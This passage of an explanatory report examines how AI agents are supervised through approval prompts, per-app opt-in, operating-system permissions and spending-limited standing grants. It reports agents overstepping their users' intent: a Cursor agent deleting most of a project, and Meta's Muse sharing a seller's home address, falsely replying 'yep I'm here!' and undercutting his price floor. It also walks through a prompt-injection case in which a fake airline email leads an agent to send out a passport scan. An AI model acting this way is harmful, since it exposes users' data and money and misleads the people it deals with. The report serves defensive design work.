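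In the example of 10,000 requests, a user with the testers' average catch rate would stop about 1.4 of the 10 dangerous ones, or about 0.5 at the late-session rate. The reviewer would stop about 9, but it would also block some harmless requests. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be about 40 here. That figure comes from an earlier test on Anthropic employees' own work, so combining it with the others gives only a rough guide.

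A weakness of the planted-command study is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so a good reviewer must also let harmless commands through.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and published the results when it made the automated reviewer the default for most individual and small-team plans. It does not list the planted commands, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resembled the ones the reviewer was built to block. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a developer whose database was at risk would have more reason to read the prompt and would know better which commands were normal for the project. Anthropic concedes in an earlier post that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the reviewer is arguably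 a step backwards.

The study covers only coding, where a dangerous request may differ from a harmless one by only a few characters. Most people would understand a request to spend €900 on a flight, so the 13.6% figure may not apply to the traveller. But the traveller could still approve the wrong date or a non-refundable fare out of habit.

Despite these limits, the planted commands are much better evidence than the approval rate, because a tester who was reviewing properly should have blocked them. Independent support comes from *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), which tested dialog boxes that people had seen many times in quick succession. When the content changed, only 14% of users noticed at once, according to Vance and colleagues' review of the literature. The tasks were different, so the closeness to 13.6% is a coincidence, but both experiments found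 that most people miss a change in a familiar prompt.

### From fatigue to "allow all"

Users who are tired of prompts can often turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed.

Users also write rules that exempt certain commands from approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% had a rule that allows anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can issue shell commands.

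The 62% includes people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command as well as people who bypass every prompt, so these figures don't all indicate recklessness. The rules that cover a whole programming language are more worrying because they look narrower than "allow everything", and a user may not realise that they are blanket grants.

Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval was a contributing factor in 80 of their 290 reports. They explain that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The figure shows that automatic approval does cause harm, but not how often, since people mostly publish reports when something has gone wrong.

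The wording of a prompt can turn a small decision into a large one. In one example, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. Codex shows a long command with an option to approve it and not be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option to change one word also removes the prompt for later edits of the same kind.

Once the user has clicked to stop the prompts, little makes them reconsider. They benefit immediately, while any harm comes later and in a different task. They also lose a regular reminder of what the agent is doing. In one of the reports, a Cursor user turned off delete protection to let the agent clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning the protection off made sense for the duplicates, but it stayed off after that job was done.

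Switching to another mode may not remove such a permission either. When Claude Code's automated reviewer is on, the software suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, but it keeps them in the user's settings and applies them again as soon as the user changes mode.

A permission like this matters most when the user is away. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Replacing many small approvals with general monitoring can be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but only while the user is there. If the user leaves the agent running overnight, it still has automatic approval, but the user is no longer monitoring it.

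Suppose the traveller had spent an afternoon comparing fares several months earlier and, after the tenth prompt, clicked "Always allow" for the travel-site tool. Every request that afternoon was a search. If the same tool can also book, that permission may now let the assistant buy a ticket at midnight, while the traveller is asleep. A prompt would at least have delayed the purchase until morning.

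*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that every method the surveyed products used to reduce approval prompts either let the agent do more unchecked or depended on a correctly configured sandbox.

### Showing fewer prompts

The obvious remedy is to ask less often and save the user's attention for requests that need it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this trade-off. In his model, software gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they have handled C requests, after which their reliability falls:

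r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests handled so far. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that he had labelled by hand. With a reviewer who could handle 25 requests before tiring (C = 25), sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best result came from sending 64% of actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending fewer let more through, because the software approved too many dangerous actions by itself. When the reviewer could handle 50 requests, the best share to send rose to 72%. Asking about everything was never the safest policy, and an attacker could exploit it by wearing the reviewer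 out with a stream of harmless requests.

Turan says this is a simulation. The finding that more oversight can reduce safety follows from his assumption about fatigue, which he did not measure in people. He judged that about two-thirds of the simulated actions needed approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work. His simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. If those rates hold more widely, cutting prompts enough to keep users fresh could raise the share of dangerous requests they catch from 5% to 17%, but they would still miss five out of six.

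Showing fewer prompts also helps only if the software can tell which ones to drop. On Turan's deliberately difficult set, the software could catch every dangerous action only by flagging almost every safe one too. There is no agreed standard of risk to aim for either. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, and the cautious one called 45 actions safe while the pragmatic one called 87. Real people might agree more or less than this, but a company that removes "unnecessary" prompts is making a judgement about risk on the user's behalf.

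Another approach is to make actions reversible so that the user can review them together later. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent can run commands without asking about each one, and the user then sees which files it added, changed or deleted. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual permission prompts (99%) and needed less user input. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still in staging, where the user could reject them.

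This suits an absent user well, because the changes can wait until morning. It also makes the changes easier to understand, because the user sees what happened to the files instead of having to predict it from a command. But it can't undo everything. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads certain sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone, and an overnight task could stall there. An email or a non-refundable ticket purchase can't be held for review either, unless the service that handles it offers a way to do so.

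### Changing or slowing the prompt

Varying a prompt's appearance has the best experimental support of the remedies for habituation. In the app store experiment, participants who saw warnings with changing colours, symbols and animations still rejected 76% of risky apps after three weeks, 21 percentage points more than those who saw the same warning each time. An older experiment described in Vance and colleagues' review found that people were less likely to ignore a warning in risky situations if its buttons changed position.

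Varying how warnings look only slows the decline, however. Participants in the experiment saw about five warnings a day, while Anthropic says coding agents can ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Nobody has shown that a new colour or animation would hold developers' attention at that rate. It also wouldn't help a user who reads the request but doesn't understand it.

A forced delay makes it harder to approve by reflex. Some of the dialogs that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested temporarily blocked the potentially dangerous option and drew attention to the most important text. The experiments took place online in single sessions, so they can't show how people would respond to weeks of enforced waiting. A five-second delay on each of 10,000 requests adds almost 14 hours of waiting, nearly all of it for harmless actions. That wait would give users another reason to turn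 prompts off, if they can.

Delays therefore make more sense for rare actions with serious consequences, such as paying for a flight or deleting a mailbox. They would also be useful on the "Always allow" button, which few products seem to treat as risky in itself. Because the user grants a permanent permission only once, a few seconds to read what it covers adds little inconvenience, and this may be the last time anyone thinks about the permission before the agent uses it unattended.

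## Opting in app by app

Per-app opt-in suits absent users because they can make the decisions before the agent starts work. Before going to bed, the traveller can decide whether the agent may use the mailbox, the calendar, the travel site and the payment card. Those four decisions replace a prompt for each search, email and purchase, so the traveller doesn't have to stay awake to answer. However, each approval covers everything the agent can do in that app, including things the traveller never thought of.

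### Who enforces the limit

How strictly an opt-in limits an agent depends on how the agent reaches the app. With a connector, the service can enforce the limit. For example, the user signs in to a mail provider and approves the access that the agent's software requests, and the provider issues a token for that access. If the token covers only reading, the provider's servers reject a command to delete, however the model has interpreted its instructions. Users of Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can similarly let it read their email without letting it send any, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026).

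Other agents look at the screen and operate apps with the mouse and keyboard, an approach called computer use. On a Mac, the user must first give the agent's software permission to record the screen and control other apps. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that these system permissions are separate from the approvals inside Codex, which determine the apps it may use. Codex's own software enforces those approvals, so if it has a flaw, macOS won't necessarily keep the agent out of a banking app that the user never approved.

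A website may be unable to detect an agent working in the user's browser. The agent works in pages where the user is already signed in, and OpenAI warns that sites may treat its clicks and form submissions as the user's own. If a site can't tell the agent from the user, it can't apply narrower limits to the agent, so those limits depend on the agent's software.

### How current agents ask

During a task, Codex asks before it uses an app. If the user chooses "Always allow", Codex can use that app in later tasks without asking, until the user removes the app from a list in the settings. Codex can't operate terminal apps, where users type commands to the computer, because that could let it bypass its own security policies. It also can't approve the system's security prompts.

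Claude Code's approvals expire sooner. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the user turns on computer use for a project and then approves each app for the current session only. The prompt lists the apps Claude would control and any extra permissions requested, such as clipboard access. It also shows how many other apps the software will hide while Claude works.

Some apps trigger an additional warning. Approving a terminal or code editor is "equivalent to shell access", which can let the agent run any command. Finder can read or write any file, and System Settings can change how the computer works. The user can still approve these apps, but Claude is limited to clicking in terminals and code editors and to viewing browsers and trading platforms.

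The two companies have made different trade-offs about forgotten permissions. A session approval can't become a standing grant that the user has forgotten, but someone has to be present to give it. An "Always allow" approval also applies to tasks that run unattended. OpenAI tells users to stay present for anything involving payments or credentials, which would rule out the traveller's purchase.

Muse lets users limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But Meta's own Facebook, Instagram and Threads apps are connected by default if they are in the same Meta account centre, so a user who doesn't want Muse there has to notice and opt out.

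| Design | What the user admits | How long approval lasts | What this means overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex computer use | An app | Until removed, with "Always allow" | Approved apps stay available, but a new one needs an answer |
| Claude Code computer use | An app | The current session | Approved apps work only while that session stays open |
| Claude in Chrome | A website | One action, or until removed | Work on approved sites can continue until a protected action |
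| Muse | An app or service | A period the user chooses | Other work can continue, but purchases wait for approval |

### What operating systems now offer

An operating system can enforce the user's choice even if the agent's own software fails, but only if the system's permissions are narrow enough. Mac permissions have been very broad. In macOS 27.2, a single setting lets an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

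Another permission, Full Disk Access, lets an app read the user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. Lung (2026), in *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps*, describes a ChatGPT feature that reads and sends text messages for the user. It needs Full Disk Access to get conversations from Apple's Messages app, so a user who wants help only with messages also has to expose files, mail and browsing history.

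Users may also lose track of which permissions they have given. In September 2026 the columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse could read his messages on a Mac, although he thought he had denied it permission. Meta replied that he must have granted it, according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. Meta says Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate connector. The public accounts don't show who was right.

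Apple responded with changes it is testing in macOS 27.3. They split the broad setting into one for assistive technology and one for apps that control other apps. Under the second, a user could let an agent work with Mail but not Messages. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) adds that users can make an app ask each time it needs access, and that an indicator appears whenever one app controls another through this setting. Some testers already find the indicator annoying. Existing permissions remain valid, so an agent with broad access today will keep it unless the user changes it.

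In macOS 27, an app that tries to open files belonging to another developer's app is denied access by default, according to release notes quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026). The system used to ask the user, who can now allow access in the settings instead. The change may help protect absent users, because the files stay closed while nobody is at the computer and no prompt appears that someone could approve by reflex.

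Microsoft began testing its own approach in Windows 11 in late 2025. Its support page *Experimental Agentic Features* describes agents that run under their own Windows accounts. The user chooses whether an agent can always open a group of personal folders, such as Documents and Pictures, must ask first, or can never open them. The separate accounts let Windows distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, which websites often can't do.

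### What phone permissions revealed

Phones provide the longest record of how people handle per-app permissions. Before installing an app, users of early Android versions saw a list of the permissions it requested and had to accept them all or not install it.

The 2012 paper *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior*, by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, tested whether people read and understood those lists. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In the survey, 17% said they paid attention to permissions when installing an app. People can misreport their own habits, but the laboratory observations gave the same figure. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions meant.

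Three years later, in *Android Permissions Remystified*, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues studied how apps used their permissions. They gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android for about a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected data, more than 100,000 per person per day. The phones also took occasional screenshots. The researchers later showed these to participants to remind them what they had been doing when an app made a request, and asked whether they would have wanted to block it.

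Participants would have blocked over a third of the requests, and at least 80% of participants would have blocked one or more. They had installed these apps and accepted their permissions, yet many objected to some of the ways the apps used them. About three-quarters of all recorded requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was active, often because the screen was off, and an agent working overnight always acts under these conditions.

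The study was small, and participants faced no consequences for saying afterwards that they would have blocked a request. Some might have changed their minds if blocking had stopped an app from working. Even so, the results are a strong argument against treating acceptance at installation as consent to everything an app does later.

Phone makers later moved the decision closer to the moment of use. In 2015 Android 6 began prompting users to grant a permission when an app first needed it, and let them withdraw permissions one at a time. Android 10 added the option to share location only while using the app. Android 11 added permissions that last for a single use, and began removing permissions from apps that the user hadn't opened for months.

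When an app asks only at first use, the user's answer may not fit later uses. In a 2017 study of 131 people, Wijesekera and colleagues built software that predicted users' decisions from the context of each request. It was right 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as asking once and reusing the answer. This implies the reused answer was wrong for very roughly one request in seven.

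Per-app opt-in probably works less well for agents than for phone apps. A torch app that asks for the camera will mostly use it the same way every time, but an agent may use a mailbox to find a receipt one day and to negotiate with a landlord the next. The most useful phone setting, "only while using the app", also has no good equivalent for agents, since an unattended agent is meant to use apps when the user isn't.

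### Why an app is a poor unit of consent

Per-app opt-in groups actions by who made the software rather than by how much harm they can do. Access to a mailbox can cover reading a cancellation notice, writing to a colleague and deleting ten years of correspondence. Choosing apps carefully would not have saved Summer Yue's messages, because an agent that sorts email needs access to the mailbox.

Apps also vary widely in what they can access. A calculator and a browser each take one click to approve, but the browser may be signed in to the user's bank, work and medical accounts. A terminal can open most of the user's files, including those of apps the user did not approve. This is why Codex does not operate terminals and Claude Code limits what Claude can do in them.

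### The Muse address incident

Even a familiar app with a narrow purpose can contain a permission the user didn't foresee. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace, where he was selling a keyboard. When a buyer asked about it, Muse agreed on a price and sent the buyer Robb's address.

The buyer arrived that night with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he gave up after 20 minutes. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Robb hadn't known about the messages, the sale or the visit.

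Robb did not mean to let Muse share his address, but he seems to have given it the technical permission to do so. Several headlines said that Muse had acted without permission, and Robb told the Guardian that he had entered the address as a pickup location but had never let Muse give it to buyers. He later learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. This account of the permissions comes from Robb, who had discussed the incident with Meta.

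Robb had a different problem with another item, for which Muse seemed to suggest that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the agent's error when the Associated Press asked, but did not comment further. The agent appears to have disregarded Robb's stated limit on the price, whereas he had stated no limit for the address because he thought the software would ask.

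Meta's current description of Muse still leaves room for this kind of misunderstanding. Purchases always need approval, but the user can turn off approval requests for other tasks. Muse could then sell a keyboard or tell a stranger where the user lives without asking, since neither is a purchase. According to SiliconANGLE, a separate tool called Sentinel checks whether the user's policies allow information to leave the virtual machine Muse runs on. This is a good safeguard against an agent that exceeds its permissions, but it helps much less when those permissions are too broad.

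TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Robb afterwards told Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me". He needed this permission from the start. It would let the agent answer questions about the keyboard while he was out but not agree to a pickup without asking him, even though both actions happen in the same app.

### How two harmless grants can leak data

Robb's address leaked within one app, but an agent can also carry data from one app to another. Suppose the traveller lets the assistant read a folder of scanned documents and, separately, read and send email. Access to the folder alone gives the assistant no way to send anything out. Access to the mailbox alone doesn't expose the passport scan. With both, an attacker could get the scan as follows:

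1. The attacker emails the traveller a fake airline notice, which says that rebooking requires a copy of the passport.
2. The assistant finds the notice while looking for the real cancellation and mistakes it for an instruction.
3. It opens the documents folder, as the traveller has allowed.
4. It emails the scan to the attacker, using the mailbox as the traveller has also allowed.

An attacker can use an agent to steal data without any step breaking a per-app rule. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison named the conditions for such an attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Access to a mailbox alone can meet all three conditions, and opting in more apps increases the data an attacker could steal.

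The number of possible routes grows much faster than the number of decisions. An agent with access to n apps can carry data from any of them to any other, which makes

n × (n − 1)

possible routes. Four apps have 12 and ten have 90. Admitting an eleventh takes one more click and adds 20 routes. This is an upper limit, because some apps can't send anything out and others hold nothing sensitive. But a prompt about the eleventh app normally describes that app alone, whereas the risk depends on what the agent can already reach.

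The user could avoid some of these leaks by giving different agents access to different apps, so that the one reading email never sees the passport. This makes the agents less useful, because combining information from several apps is often the reason for having an agent. An agent rebooking a flight, for example, needs the cancellation notice, the calendar and the passport details.

### What opting in by app does well

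Despite these weaknesses, per-app opt-in has important advantages. It asks for few decisions, so the user is more likely to pay attention to each one than to the fiftieth prompt in a session. The question is also easier to understand, because most people know what their photo library contains but few could say what a particular shell command will do. And a list of apps is short enough to read before leaving an agent to run overnight.

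The greatest strength of per-app opt-in is that it keeps the agent out of apps the user hasn't selected. If an agent has no route to the photo library, it can't leak or delete the photos, even if it follows instructions in a malicious email or loses earlier instructions from its context. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement or require the user to predict how the agent might misuse the photos.

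Excluding an app works only if something outside the model enforces the exclusion and no approved app offers a way around it. Leaving out the banking app achieves little if the agent can use a browser that is signed in to the bank. The traveller would be safer giving the assistant separate connectors for mail and calendar than giving it their everyday browser. If the travel site has no connector, a browser profile signed in only to that site would be nearly as safe.

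### Whether the app may refuse

A user's opt-in may not be enough, because the company behind an app may not want agents using it. The main American dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop and place orders through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly accessing private customer accounts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

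The dispute has centred on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that covers accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she found Perplexity had probably broken the law because Amazon had not authorised its access, whether or not customers had. She relied on an earlier case, Power Ventures, which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises as letting platforms revoke a third party's access regardless of the user's consent. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

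On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order. It reasoned that the law concerns access by a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026), so the customer was the one accessing Amazon. The judges put weight on how Comet works. It takes screenshots on the user's own computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. It "cannot operate wholly independently", according to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

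This reasoning may help an absent user less. Muse, for example, runs on a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud. If such an agent shopped overnight while the customer's own devices were off, a court could still say the customer was using a tool, since the customer gave the order. But the court could not cite screenshots from the customer's computer, and the customer would not be directing the agent while it shopped.

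In September the appeals court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, claiming that evidence from Perplexity's servers contradicted what the company had told the court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By 1 December the district court had removed parts of the new complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

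The August ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents into its store. Amazon blocked Muse in September, and in late November Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* still listed Amazon as a "notable hold-out". A user's permission can be legally valid but useless in practice. If an airline's website blocks agents, a traveller's assistant can't book there, even if the traveller has given it permission.

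Letting an agent into an app also affects people other than the user. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, even if they never agreed to that. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, has raised the same problem with operating systems. In 2025 it began blocking screenshots of its Windows app to keep chats out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly captures the screen. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, Signal complained that Microsoft had given developers no proper tool for this and warned that the block could interfere with screen readers for blind users. Signal's leaders have since called for a setting that lets developers keep agents out of their apps.

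Android 16 has a feature called AppFunctions that lets developers publish particular actions for agents to use, such as creating a note. An agent that uses only these actions has the developer's consent as well as the user's, and the developer can leave out dangerous actions. But an agent that operates an app through its screen doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

In China, voluntary industry standards have called for "dual authorisation", under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the app. Whether an agent needs the app's permission became a practical question in December 2025, when ByteDance released a phone assistant that could operate other companies' apps. Some users were logged out of WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and ByteDance turned off the assistant's ability to use it.

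Dual authorisation gives every app a veto, which companies can use for different purposes. Signal wants to protect people whose messages an agent might read without their consent. Amazon cites security, but Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to keep customers looking at advertisements, which agents ignore. The case for a veto is much stronger when it protects other people's private information than when it protects a company's sales. A rule could let apps exclude agents from private conversations but not from a customer's own orders. This would give Signal most of what it asks for without letting a shop decide which assistant its customers may use.

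## Standing grants with limits

A standing grant permits a class of actions in advance, within limits that software checks at every call. It can control both which services an agent can reach and how much the agent may do there, while per-app opt-in controls only the first. The traveller could let the assistant book a replacement flight overnight, up to a certain price, without letting it buy anything else the travel site sells.

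### What the record contains

The grant has to be a record that software can read, because a limit that exists only in the conversation can drop out of the agent's context, as Summer Yue's did. The table lists nine fields, with their values for the flight.

| Field | What it limits | The traveller's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which software may use the grant | The travel assistant only |
| Actions | The permitted operations | Search for flights and book a seat |
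| Resources | The accounts, data and money within reach | One travel site, one card, and the passport details stored on that site |
| Conditions | The circumstances in which the agent may act | One passenger, arriving by 12:30 p.m. |
| Amount per action | The cost of each purchase | $400 a booking, including taxes and fees |
| Total | The cost of all purchases together | $600 |
| Rate | The number of actions in a period | Two bookings in 12 hours |
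| Expiry | When the grant ends | 10 a.m., 12 hours after approval |
| Onward delegation | Whether the agent may pass its authority on | Not allowed |

The traveller allows two bookings in case the airline cancels the replacement flight as well. The grant needs a separate field for onward delegation because adding agents can increase the possible loss. If the assistant handed the job to another company's booking agent and each could spend $600, the traveller could lose $1,200. A grant that allows delegation should make all the agents share one spending limit.

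The traveller may also have explicit denials that override any grant. Here, no agent may email identity documents or cancel an existing booking.

### Checking a call

Each time the assistant requests an action, software outside the model compares the request with the record:

1. **Explicit denials.** If a denial covers the call, the software blocks it, even if a grant would allow it.
2. **Scope.** The agent, action and resource must all match the grant.
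3. **Conditions.** The details of the call, such as the arrival time, must meet the conditions.
4. **Remaining budget and expiry.** The price must fit within both the limit per booking and what is left of the total. At least one booking must remain, and the grant must still be in force. The software then sets the money aside, so that two calls made at the same moment can't both spend it.
5. **Execution and logging.** The software runs exactly the call it checked, records the result, and updates the total and the number of bookings. If the purchase fails, it releases the money.

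If no grant matches, the software blocks the call and adds it to a list for the user to review in the morning. Yan's experimental permission system instead shows a prompt when it has no rule for an action, which suits a user who is present.

Denials take precedence so that a broad permission can't cancel a specific prohibition. Even if the traveller clicked "Always allow" for the mailbox months ago, the ban on emailing identity documents should still hold.

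The assistant's night might go like this:

| Time | Requested action | Result | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 p.m. | Search for flights | Allowed | $600 |
| 10:40 p.m. | Book a $290 seat arriving at 3 p.m. | Blocked, arrives too late | $600 |
| 10:45 p.m. | Book a $340 seat arriving at 11 a.m. | Allowed | $260 |
| 11:30 p.m. | Email a passport scan to "airline support" | Blocked by an explicit denial | $260 |
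| 1:40 a.m. | Book a $310 seat after a second cancellation | Blocked, over the remaining total | $260 |
| 1:50 a.m. | Book a $240 seat arriving at noon | Allowed | $20 |

The software could have bought the $310 seat if it had counted the refund for the second cancelled flight. But refunds can take days, and an airline may give a voucher instead, so the cautious rule is to count money as spent until it is refunded.

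The check has to run on every call, because the assistant uses the same booking tool for a $240 seat and a $2,400 one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they controlled which tools the model could use but did not authorise each call.

### The most a grant can cost

The count, the price limit and the total together determine the most the assistant can spend:

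maximum spending = min(number of bookings × limit per booking, total)

For the flight, this is min(2 × $400, $600) = $600. The traveller can work this out before going to bed, without predicting which seat the assistant will choose or whether it will misread an email.

An expiry time gives far less protection than a limit on total spending or the number of bookings. Suppose the grant had the $400 limit per booking and the 12-hour expiry, but neither of those other limits. An assistant stuck in a loop could book one seat a minute, making 720 bookings for $288,000. The card's credit limit would probably stop it sooner, but the assistant might still spend thousands of dollars more than the traveller meant to risk. Even with a one-hour expiry, the maximum would be $24,000.

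The total is reliable only if a single record tracks it. If the travel site and the card company each kept a separate count for different purchases, combined spending could pass $600 while each count stayed below it. Renewal also resets the count, so a $600 grant that renews every night allows $18,000 over 30 nights.

### Harms that a spending cap does not limit

Many of the mistakes the assistant could make involve no spending, so the $600 spending cap would not stop them. The assistant could send the passport details to the wrong company, delete the airline's emails, or tell the host that the traveller isn't coming. The cap also doesn't prevent some financial losses. For example, the traveller would lose $900 if the assistant cancelled a non-refundable return ticket worth that amount, even though the cancellation would add no charge to the card.

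Limits on quantity help with some of these harms. A grant could allow one email to one named person. But the number of actions is often a poor measure of the damage, since a single email can carry an entire address book and a single command can delete a folder with ten years of messages. Disclosure is especially hard to limit by number, because a thief may need only one copy of a passport scan.

The grant therefore has to control these harms through its other fields. It can omit permission to delete, name the only permitted recipient, or allow the agent to move messages to the trash but not to empty it. It can also limit what the agent sees. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the data that a tool returns to the model as a separate level of control, where software can remove sensitive fields. If the travel site fills in the stored passport number itself, the assistant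 can complete the booking without receiving the number, so it can't leak it.

### How OAuth carries permissions

External services also need a way to check what the user has allowed. Many connectors handle this with OAuth, a standard that lets software use someone's account at another service without the password. When the user approves a connector, the service issues an access token, which the software includes with each later request. Short labels called scopes describe the access, such as reading a calendar or sending mail.

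Scopes are often much broader than the task requires. *OAuthHub* (2026), which analysed 62 apps from Google's marketplace, gives the example of a Slack add-on for Google Drive. The add-on needed only to create files and change their sharing settings, but it had permission to see, edit, create and delete all the user's Drive files. Developers can't always ask for less, because the service decides which scopes exist.

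The Model Context Protocol advises software to start with few scopes and request more as needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), but a user who is away can't approve those later requests.

An OAuth access token often lasts about an hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. But the service may also issue a refresh token, which the software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The assistant's own access can therefore outlast any single token and continues for as long as the service keeps renewing it. With one-hour tokens, an assistant would use 12 during the traveller's grant. To enforce the 10 a.m. expiry, the service has to stop issuing new tokens in time for the last one to expire by then.

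A scope also has no natural place for a price. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023 as RFC 9396, addresses this by letting software send a structured description of the access it wants. A request for the flight might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "flight_booking",
  "actions": ["search", "book"],
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_per_booking": 400,
  "max_bookings": 2,
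  "max_total": 600,
  "arrive_by": "12:30"
}
```

The standard defines general fields such as "type" and "actions" and leaves the rest to each service. A travel site would have to define "max_total", show it to the traveller in plain language, and keep the running total. The extension can carry a detailed grant, but the limits have no effect unless the service enforces them.

### Payment mandates for an absent buyer

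The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, comes closest to a standard for grants like the traveller's. Its first version focused on purchases made with the user present, and version 0.2 adds detailed rules for purchases made while the user is away. Work on the protocol will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards.

AP2 records the user's permission in signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it approves one specific purchase. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase for an absent user works as follows:

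1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate containing the user's limits.
2. A trusted screen displays them, and the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Ordinary code must run this screen, so a language model can't alter what the user sees.
3. The mandates are signed with a key that stands for the user's approval. They also name the agent's own key, so another agent can't use them.
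4. The user leaves. The agent later fills a shopping cart, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
5. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact purchase and links them to the open ones.
6. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the purchase against the payment limits and issues a payment token.
7. The merchant checks the cart against the checkout limits and starts the payment. The payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to that cart.
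8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Several parties check the limits on a standing grant, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires them to use deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. Even if a malicious web page takes control of the agent, the merchant and the credential provider should still reject a purchase that breaks the limits.

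Most of the traveller's grant fits into the current version:

| The traveller's limit | AP2's equivalent |
|---|---|
| $400 a booking | A range for the payment amount |
| Two bookings | A maximum number of uses |
| $600 in total | A budget |
| One travel site | A list of allowed merchants and payees |
| One card | A list of allowed payment methods |
| 12 hours | An expiry time |
| Arrival by 12:30 p.m. | None of the standard constraints |

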